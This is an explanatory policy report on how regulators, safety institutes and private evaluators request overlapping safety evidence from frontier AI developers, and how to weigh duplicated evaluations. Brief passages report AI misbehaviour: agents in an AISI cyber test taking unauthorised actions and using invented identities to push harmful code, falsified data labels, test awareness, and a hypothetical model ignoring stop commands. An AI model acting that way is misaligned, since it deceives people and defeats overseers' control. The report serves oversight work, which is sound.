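# Many overseers requesting overlapping evaluations from the same AI developer

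## Who asks AI developers for safety evidence, and why the requests overlap

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before a developer releases a model, and again afterwards, outside bodies called overseers ask it for evidence that the model is safe. Overseers include regulators, government testing institutes, private firms and charities.

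Developers test their own models, but they also want to sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and adds that a company may fail to foresee the harm its system can do in other people's hands. Both are reasons for outsiders to request further tests. Outside testing by AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI, its American counterpart, has also found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed.

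### What overseers ask for

Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do despite its safeguards. To test what the model can do, a tester might give it a simulated company network and record whether it breaks in. To test what it tends to do, the tester might count how often it lies in a task where lying would help it succeed. To test the safeguards, the tester might try to coax the model into explaining how to grow a pathogen, which it would normally refuse to do.

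To run such tests itself, an overseer needs access to the model. The most limited kind is "black-box" access, in which the tester sends questions and reads answers as any customer would. With "white-box" access, the tester can examine the model's internal workings. Other arrangements fall in between, such as letting the tester read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access.

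Overseers ask for less when they request test results, since the developer runs the tests and reports the results. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but they often leave out how they did the testing, and a reader cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

Documents on safety practice concern the company more than the model. They cover how managers decide that a model is too dangerous to release, who can stop a launch, and how the company guards the model against theft. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. US state laws make some of these compulsory, and others are voluntary. For example, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme for public reports in September 2026, after identifying six new incidents.

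Finally, an overseer may ask for an independent audit, in which an outsider with access to confidential material checks whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception. They count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, as one of the first audits to reach the lowest level. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

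A developer can share some kinds of evidence freely while restricting others. If it supplies test results but refuses access, the overseer cannot check those results.

### Three kinds of overseer

A regulator acts under a statute, so a developer that refuses a lawful demand breaks the law. The main example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*. The rules require developers of the largest models to report incidents and carry out adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. California and New York have their own laws on frontier developers.

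The statute also limits what a regulator can require. Brundage and colleagues compared the texts and found that neither state law covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI or AI's part in self-harm. The EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, covers them in part. A Californian official concerned about these harms has to use another law or ask developers to provide evidence voluntarily.

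Government AI safety institutes can test models only when developers agree. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they were technical bodies with a clear safety mandate but no regulatory powers. They cannot compel access to a model or stop its release. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time.

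Institutes have expertise, but the amount varies. CAISI, which the US government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The terms of a voluntary arrangement also do not have to be public. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a participating company had agreed to.

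Private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and commercial contractors such as Booz Allen, cannot compel developers to do anything. Their rights come from a contract with the developer, usually a confidential one written for the occasion. Brundage and colleagues observe that the developer can heavily influence when the test happens, what it covers and what gets published. A developer's own policy may promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with outside evaluators if the company decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

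This dependence raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the companies they test. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers, and people in the industry say that the field has always been small and that former employees are the people who know how to test these models. A law requiring audits would put private evaluators in a stronger position. The pact that President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026 includes independent audits, but it is also voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

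### Why the requests overlap

Overseers have very few companies to ask. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips and so much money that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international oversight could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. In his comparison with the nuclear trade, each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. He acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the argument. The number of companies is still small, at least in the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six signed the September pact.

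The overseers also worry about many of the same risks. Araujo and colleagues list cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse among the risks that the institutes test for. Belfield adds loss of control, in which people can no longer monitor or correct what an AI system does. In the comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the two state laws and the EU code all cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, though the state laws cover the first two only in part. This overlap is to be expected because a cyberattack or an epidemic can start in one country and do damage in another, so no government can leave these risks entirely to the developer's home country.

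Requests also overlap because overseers have separate mandates. An official with a legal duty to assess a model usually cannot meet that duty by filing a letter from a foreign institute unless a rule says the letter counts, and such rules are scarce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written largely by researchers in Beijing, rated the readiness of 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates and enforcing decisions across borders, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing information about risks. The ratings rest on public information, so they would miss private channels between institutes, but they suggest that overseers still ordinarily get information by asking the developer.

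Distrust between states is another reason for governments to request evidence from developers themselves. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings in deference to the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the centre money and attention. In either case, a government in London or Brussels cannot rely on the findings unless Washington shares them privately. The United States and China trust each other even less. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but Curi found that some thought this unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

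In 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned a conference of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, that AI policy could fragment unless authorities around the world agreed on a common approach. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions that had a safety institute or a similar body in October 2024. By August 2026, more than half of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference survey had reasonably stable arrangements for regulating AI and coordinating the agencies involved. The two counts measure different things, and neither includes private auditors, but more bodies might now ask a developer for safety evidence than in 2024.

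Clegg's warning deserves some caution because Meta had an obvious interest in lighter regulation and the warning did not measure costs. Mills reported that developers now object to the EU's evaluation rules over expense and trade secrets, but those objections would apply even if the EU were the only body asking. It is also unclear what the companies would prefer. A White House official told Curi that the leading developers "haven't agreed on anything".

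### Overlap, duplication and conflict

The general complaint about too many requests runs together situations that call for different treatment.

Some overlap does no harm. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, described this as one of the first real signs of collaboration between such bodies. The company could deal with both governments together, and each government got findings that its own staff had helped to produce.

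Duplication is repeated work from which nobody learns anything. For example, if a model causes a serious incident that its developer must report under both California and New York law, the developer's staff write up the same facts on two forms. Each state has good reason to want the report, but the second write-up is wasted work that a common form would eliminate.

A second evaluation for the same danger is worth having when its result differs from the first, but that is hard to predict from a list of requests. Two tests that look identical in the list can produce different results for the same model because, as the World Internet Conference points out, testers may classify the risk differently or set different tasks.

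Demands conflict when a developer can meet one only by refusing the other. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It had reversed that request by mid-October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). While the request stood, neither company could both give AISI early access and do what the White House asked, although each government had only made a request. A common form does not resolve this kind of conflict, because one party still has to give way.

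The first of two problems is the burden that overlapping requests place on the developer and, to some extent, on the overseers, who draw on the same small pool of experts. Deeper audits cost more, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear an expense that the others avoid.

The second problem is that when many overseers do not share information, a developer can choose what each of them learns. A company could give one institute several weeks with a model without safeguards and another a few days with the finished product, and neither would know about the difference. It could tell a regulator that a risk is under control and tell an auditor that it is still studying the risk. Cutting the number of requests would ease the burden, but it could also remove a second answer that someone could have used to check the first.

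## Listing the requests and finding where they overlap

An inventory of requests has one row for each item an overseer requests from a developer, rather than one per law, because a single statute can require several items. Illinois's statute requires a large developer to provide a safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments, a yearly audit and a statement of ownership. For each item, the compiler records who receives it, what it contains, what triggers the request, how long the developer has to respond and the penalty for refusing. It also helps to note when the duty begins and when the deadline starts running.

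Anyone can compile the legal duties from published statutes, but only the developer knows all of its confidential agreements and contracts. An overseer that wants the full list therefore has to ask the developer.

The compiler should work from the legal texts, because summaries go out of date and simplify. For example, the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 was to take effect ninety days later, in March 2026, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, changes the date to 1 January 2027. Summaries can also simplify thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists four things that each count as a catastrophic risk, including death or serious injury to 50 or more people. Under the statute, an event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause damage of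 over $1 billion, and it counts only if the model causes it in one of three ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

### The main regimes in December 2026

Only the EU's and California's duties apply to developers today. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays two of its main requirements for another year.

| Regime | What the developer provides, and to whom | Trigger and deadline | Start | Maximum penalty |
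|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office: safety framework, model report, incident reports, documents on demand, model access for evaluations | Model report by market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days; demands at any time | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Public: framework, transparency report. Office of Emergency Services: incident reports, internal-use summaries | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
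| New York, RAISE Act | Public: framework, transparency report. Office in the Department of Financial Services: incident reports, internal-use summaries, ownership statement | Transparency report by release; incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months; statement every two years | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Public: framework, transparency report, redacted audit report. Emergency management agency: incident reports, internal-use summaries, ownership statement, redacted audit report. Attorney General: incident reports, redacted audit report | Transparency report by release; incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months; audit and statement every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
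| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal government: access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary; framework finished August 2026 | None |
| AISI testing | AISI: access to models | By agreement, usually before release | Voluntary | None |

The EU regime covers the most models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs the strictest oversight, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The three state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds creates duties under the AI Act but none under the state laws, however capable it is, so the compiler needs to know each model's training compute before filling in any other column.

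A developer that signs the code of practice gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits severe risks. By the time it puts a new model on the European market, it also submits a model report, which describes the model, the tests and their results, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code also expects independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. One EU duty can therefore lead to several requests from private evaluators. A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

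Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to make its own demands. It can require documents from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access. A developer can list these demands but cannot plan for them, because they have no set schedule.

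California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core template they share. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state government summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

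The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty when a large developer fails to report an incident. It does not mention smaller frontier developers, which have the same duty to report. Summaries tend to omit this gap, which also appears in Illinois's penalty clause.

New York's law once differed much more from California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed a yearly audit and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments also require large developers to file an ownership statement before operating a frontier model in the state. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements, which California's agency cannot do, so New York's part of the inventory may grow.

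Illinois kept the audit that New York dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of the company's compliance, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a safety audit of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed its framework and met its other disclosure duties. A company could pass with a dangerous model if its framework were weak enough. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency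 and the Attorney General. Illinois also reserves regulation of frontier models to the state, so its cities cannot add their own requests.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 covers models based on what they can do. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the director of the National Security Agency decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that the government assesses cyber capabilities through a classified process. A developer therefore cannot look up whether its model qualifies and has to ask the government.

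Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that a draft in May allowed 90 days. Trusted partners may receive a model before the public does, so the government's access could begin more than 30 days before the public launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for this period. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Because the White House has kept the terms of its voluntary framework private, an outsider listing the requests can't complete the entry for it.

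Britain has no comparable statute, so an inventory based only on laws would miss AISI's voluntary tests, which can demand more of a developer than a state filing does. The three state laws mostly add paperwork, and none requires a developer to give the state access to a model. The AI Office, the US government and AISI all ask for access, so they are the overseers most likely to compete for time with a new model.

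### How to measure overlap

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured similar overlap in computer security. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) compared the rules that four federal agencies impose on state governments they share data with. The agencies were the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS).

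GAO used a federal catalogue of 1,682 security controls as its common list. It selected the 616 controls for which each agency sets its own value, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. For each agency, GAO then counted the requirements that no other agency had, those whose value differed from at least one other agency's, and those that left out part of the catalogue's guidance.

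Differing values, which GAO calls "conflicting parameters", affected 49% of the requirements at CMS, 60% at the IRS, 61% at the FBI and 79% at the Social Security Administration. These percentages cover only the controls for which agencies choose a value, where disagreement is most likely. GAO left out the other 1,066 controls.

The requirements that GAO calls conflicting were generally compatible, because a state could comply by following the strictest one. For example, CMS told states to keep audit records for ten years, the IRS for seven and the FBI for one, so a state that kept them for ten years satisfied all three. GAO's other examples are similar. Complying still took effort. At least 34 of the 46 state security chiefs who answered the question reported moderate to very great increases in elapsed time, staff hours and spending on equipment and software. None of the four agencies had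 a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others, and some states had to supply the same documents more than once.

The FBI and the Social Security Administration later revised their rules to follow the catalogue more closely. GAO found that this resolved many of the differences at the FBI and most of those at the Social Security Administration, and it has closed 11 of its 12 recommendations as implemented. GAO says only that the changes may have reduced the burden on states, so the evidence that the rules became more consistent is stronger than the evidence that they became easier to follow.

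The same method can be adapted to AI in four steps:

1. Choose a list of fields before comparing the requests, such as the deadline, the recipient and the facts that a report must contain.
2. Enter each overseer's requirement for every field, and leave a blank where it asks for nothing.
3. Mark each field as the same content, the same content in another form, or conflicting. Reserve "conflicting" for cases in which the developer cannot satisfy both overseers.
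4. Count the marks. Count separately the fields in which the values differ, as GAO did, because these create extra work even when there is no conflict.

AI oversight has no equivalent of the federal catalogue, so whoever compiles the requests has to choose the fields, and the percentages change with that choice. They are most useful when someone applies the same fields again a year later to see whether the overseers' requests have become more alike.

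### Three requests compared

The table below applies these steps to incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and safety frameworks. The EU column describes the duties of a developer that has signed the code.

| Field | Among the three states | Between the states and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Incident: what counts | Same content | Another form: the EU covers more kinds of harm |
| Incident: facts required | Same content | Another form: the EU asks for more detail |
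| Incident: deadline | Another form: 72 hours or 15 days | Another form: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Internal use: content | Same content | Another form: the model report covers part of it |
| Internal use: schedule | Another form: New York must agree to a change | No separate EU schedule |
| Framework: topics | Same content | Another form: the EU covers more risks |
| Framework: who sees it | Same content: the public, with redactions | Another form: the AI Office, without redactions |
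| Framework: notice of changes | Same content: publication within 30 days | Another form: the AI Office within five business days |

For incident reports, the states share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that leads to death or injury, and a loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers the model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition includes any death or serious harm to health to which the model contributed, serious damage to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious security breaches involving the model. If thieves copied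 a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer might have to report the theft to the EU but not to any of the states.

The states ask for little information about an incident. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists the date, why the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The EU code also lists the chain of events, the people affected, the developer's response and a root cause analysis. A report written for the EU would therefore contain nearly everything the states ask for, but a state report would omit most of what the EU requests.

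Deadlines differ in length and starting point. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the second starting point. California allows 15 days from discovery. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The code sets this at two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

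Internal use means the company's own use of a model, for example to write code or do research, sometimes months before customers receive it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* requires a large developer to send the state a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York and Illinois use the same phrase. A developer that did no assessment that quarter would apparently have nothing to send. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office has to agree to the change. The EU code has no separate summary, but the model report must explain how the developer uses the model, including in building and overseeing other models. The report reaches the AI Office around the time of market release, so a state may hear of the risks first if the company has used the model privately for months.

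The safety frameworks overlap most. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten topics, including risk thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, cybersecurity and incident response, and California and Illinois list the same ten. Only New York asks the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. Covering the same topics guarantees little about the quality of the frameworks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

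Under the EU code, a framework must also cover harmful manipulation of people, which the state definitions omit, and cyberattacks in which a human uses the model as a tool. The state definitions count a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer can still write one framework that covers everything, give the AI Office the full version and publish a redacted one. But because the state laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, a promise it adds to comply with the EU code could become enforceable in New York.

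By GAO's measure, the states differ on two of the eight fields (25%): the deadline for incident reports and the schedule for internal-use summaries. Including the EU adds a third, the notice period for framework changes. No field contains a strict conflict, because a developer that always met the earliest deadline and answered the longest list of questions would comply with all four regimes.

Real conflicts are more likely over access and secrecy. The White House's short-lived request to hold models back from AISI was a conflict over timing. The classified cyber tests could produce another conflict if the US government shared a classified result with a developer and the AI Office then demanded all the developer's evidence on cyber risk. The developer might then have to break either American secrecy rules or the AI Act. No such case is publicly known, but the inventory should record which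 evidence is classified.

### One incident, three reports

Nobody outside government yet knows how often a single incident leads to several reports. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines interact.

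Suppose that in 2027 a frontier model controls the ventilation of a chemical plant in Antwerp. It ignores the operators' commands to stop, and a worker dies. The developer, which is based in San Francisco and also offers the model in New York, learns these facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March.

The death counts as a critical safety incident in California and New York because a loss of control caused it, even though only one person died. New York's law covers the accident in Belgium because its scope depends on where developers build, deploy or operate the model. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, but California's law has no express territorial limit, so a cautious developer would report to both states.

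New York's report is due first, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The EU's initial report is due on Thursday 11 March, ten days after the developer learned of the model's part in the death. California's is due on Tuesday 16 March. If Illinois's law also applied, the developer would send a fourth report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General by the same deadline as New York's.

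If the same fault could kill someone at another plant, all three state laws set a more urgent deadline: the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. That authority need not be the state's own AI regulator, so one warning to the right emergency service might satisfy all three laws.

Every report includes the date, the basic facts and the reasons the incident qualifies. The developer could write these up once and send California its copy on 4 March, twelve days early. This would save work, but California would receive a first impression instead of the findings of a two-week investigation. New York's office may pass its report to other government bodies, which could include California's, but does not have to.

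The rules also differ on updates. The EU code requires them at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and then a final report within 60 days. New York and Illinois allow a developer to amend its report but do not require it. On 4 March, the company might tell New York that a faulty sensor seems to have caused the accident. By 11 March, its engineers might have found that the model had received the commands and ignored them, and the company would report this to Brussels. Both statements could be honest, but New York would still have the wrong explanation unless the developer chose to correct it. Sending every correction to every recipient would prevent this with little extra work. An overseer that later finds both accounts should check their dates before concluding that the developer misled anyone.

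## Deciding whether a second evaluation is worth its cost

When one overseer has already tested a model for a particular danger, a second overseer has to decide whether to test for it again. A second test takes people, computing power and time that the overseer and the developer could use for something else, but it might catch a flaw that the first test missed or give people more reason to believe a reassuring result.

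### What another evaluation costs

Staff time is the most obvious cost. The developer's engineers set up access, explain how the model works and answer questions, while the evaluator's staff design the tests, run them and read the results. Neither side usually publishes what this costs. AISI's yearly budget of roughly $80 million also covers research and grants, so a single evaluation's cost can't be worked out from it.

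OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had three days to test the model. It also reports an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time for the measured part of OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, excluding the models used to generate the attacks. Few outside evaluators could afford a search of that size.

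Secure access costs more when the evaluator needs to see more than a customer would. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that evaluators need enough access to the model and information about it to do their work, while the developer wants to keep a proprietary system secret. Each new evaluator adds people, accounts and computers from which secrets could leak. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and drew up a matrix that matches kinds of access to the risks they create (2026).

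The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which the evaluator could test a model without revealing its prompts to Google. A developer that builds such a system could reuse it with other evaluators, so the first secure evaluation probably costs more than later ones.

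Tests of dangerous abilities can also go wrong. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a cyber test that AISI ran in 2026 with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent offered harmful code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to try to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Afterwards, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and AISI changed the security of its test environment. Every additional test site needs the same precautions, and a failure at one may interrupt work at others.

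Expert evaluators are probably the scarcest resource. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards. Developers had run 68% of them internally, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card, and the same outside organisations kept appearing across developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluation reports between April 2025 and September 2026. Demand is growing, as Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Repeating someone else's test takes specialists' time away from dangers that nobody has examined.

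Tests that run one after another can also delay a release.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that overlapping oversight raises costs for companies. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China, in which companies deliver public projects under contract. They found that contractors' compliance costs rose with the overlap between government bodies, though not linearly. Chinese contractors are very different from AI developers, so the study offers some support for the idea that overlap raises developers' costs, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

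### Duplicate filings under state laws

The strongest complaints about duplication in AI concern paperwork. Omaar points out in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* that New York and California regulate the same companies for the same risks, yet meeting one state's requirements does not satisfy the other's. New York also sets a separate deadline, requires an ownership statement, and charges large developers a share of the cost of running its new office. Omaar calls the result "a compliance tax" that diverts money from safety research to administration, but does not estimate how much.

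One reply to concerns about cost is that the companies can easily afford the filings, most of which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If the New York filings required five extra full-time employees at $300,000 each, surely a generous estimate for a few reports a year, the total of $1.5 million would be about 0.3% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and far less for the leading ones. This reply is weaker for smaller frontier developers, though they have fewer duties.

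A cost is not worthwhile just because a company can afford it. A second evaluation differs from a second filing because someone examines the model again and might reach a different answer. When a developer sends the same incident report to two states, nobody tests anything again, and if the developer has misunderstood the incident, both states receive the same mistake. The second filing is useful because another office can act on it, and a common form would preserve that benefit.

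### What a second evaluator can add

The classic defence of duplication in government is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. It begins with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this redundancy and argued that overlapping agencies can protect a government from error in the same way.

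The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, similarly says that a third party can confirm a safety claim, bring an independent method and supply extra expertise. The independent method matters most for catching errors, because two evaluators who use the same method will tend to miss the same things. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which reveal little about the developer's internal systems and practices. Another evaluator using the same interface would leave this gap, but one working in the developer's offices, with access like an employee's, might close it.

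An agency might put in less effort when it has a backup, whereas an aircraft part performs the same with or without a spare. Earlier work on redundancy had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed, but *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own level of effort. Each may then do less because it expects another to do the work. An AISI team that knows the AI Office will test for the same danger could reasonably decide to spend its time elsewhere, and the AI Office could do the same if it expects AISI to run the test.

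Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that one evaluator would find with probability 0.6. A second evaluator is equally good, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Both miss the flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so adding the second evaluator raises the chance of finding it from 0.6 to 0.84.

If their errors are correlated, the second evaluator is more likely to miss the flaw when the first has missed it. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it with probability 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, where 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. The chance of detection drops to 0.72. If each evaluator also relaxes, so that its own chance of finding the flaw falls to 0.4, the results are much worse:

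| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two evaluators at 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Two evaluators at 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Two relaxed evaluators with correlated errors cost more than one diligent evaluator and can do worse. At this correlation, the pair does worse once each evaluator's chance of catching a problem drops below about 0.475. If their errors are independent, that threshold falls to about 0.37.

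When both evaluators stay diligent, the second raises the chance of detecting a flaw by *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), where *p* is each evaluator's chance of finding it and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The gain is largest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the errors are perfectly correlated. Further evaluators add less. With independent errors and *p* at 0.6, the second adds 0.24 and the third about 0.10.

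An overseer should keep a second evaluation if the added chance of detecting a flaw, multiplied by the expected loss from that flaw, exceeds the evaluation's cost. The expected loss accounts for the chance that the flaw doesn't exist. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million. A second evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 with the first adds 0.12 to the chance of detection, which is worth $12 million if detection prevents the damage. If the evaluation costs $2 million in total, it is worth having. But if the second evaluator mostly reruns the first one's tests and the correlation is 0.95, the gain is worth only $1.2 million and the overseer should drop the evaluation.

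Nobody appears to have measured either number for AI evaluators, so an overseer has to estimate both. The correlation is easier to estimate than it sounds, because evaluators who use the same test questions or tools, have the same access, or hire from the same small community will probably make similar mistakes.

An overseer should also consider spending the same money on improving the first evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. If $2 million of extra time and access raised the first evaluator's chance of finding the flaw from 0.6 to 0.75, that would be better than adding a second evaluator with correlated errors, which raises the combined chance to 0.72.

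### What GPT-6 Astra's outside testers found

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Five named organisations and four unnamed private firms tested it, in addition to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI published the outside testers' main results next to its own, so readers can compare them.

| Tester | Subject | What it added | What it largely repeated |
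|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unauthorised behaviour; how well people can monitor the model | Attacks on outside software projects in simulations; missing summaries of the model's reasoning | The model's increased control over its chain of thought |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | Signs that the model knows it is in a test |
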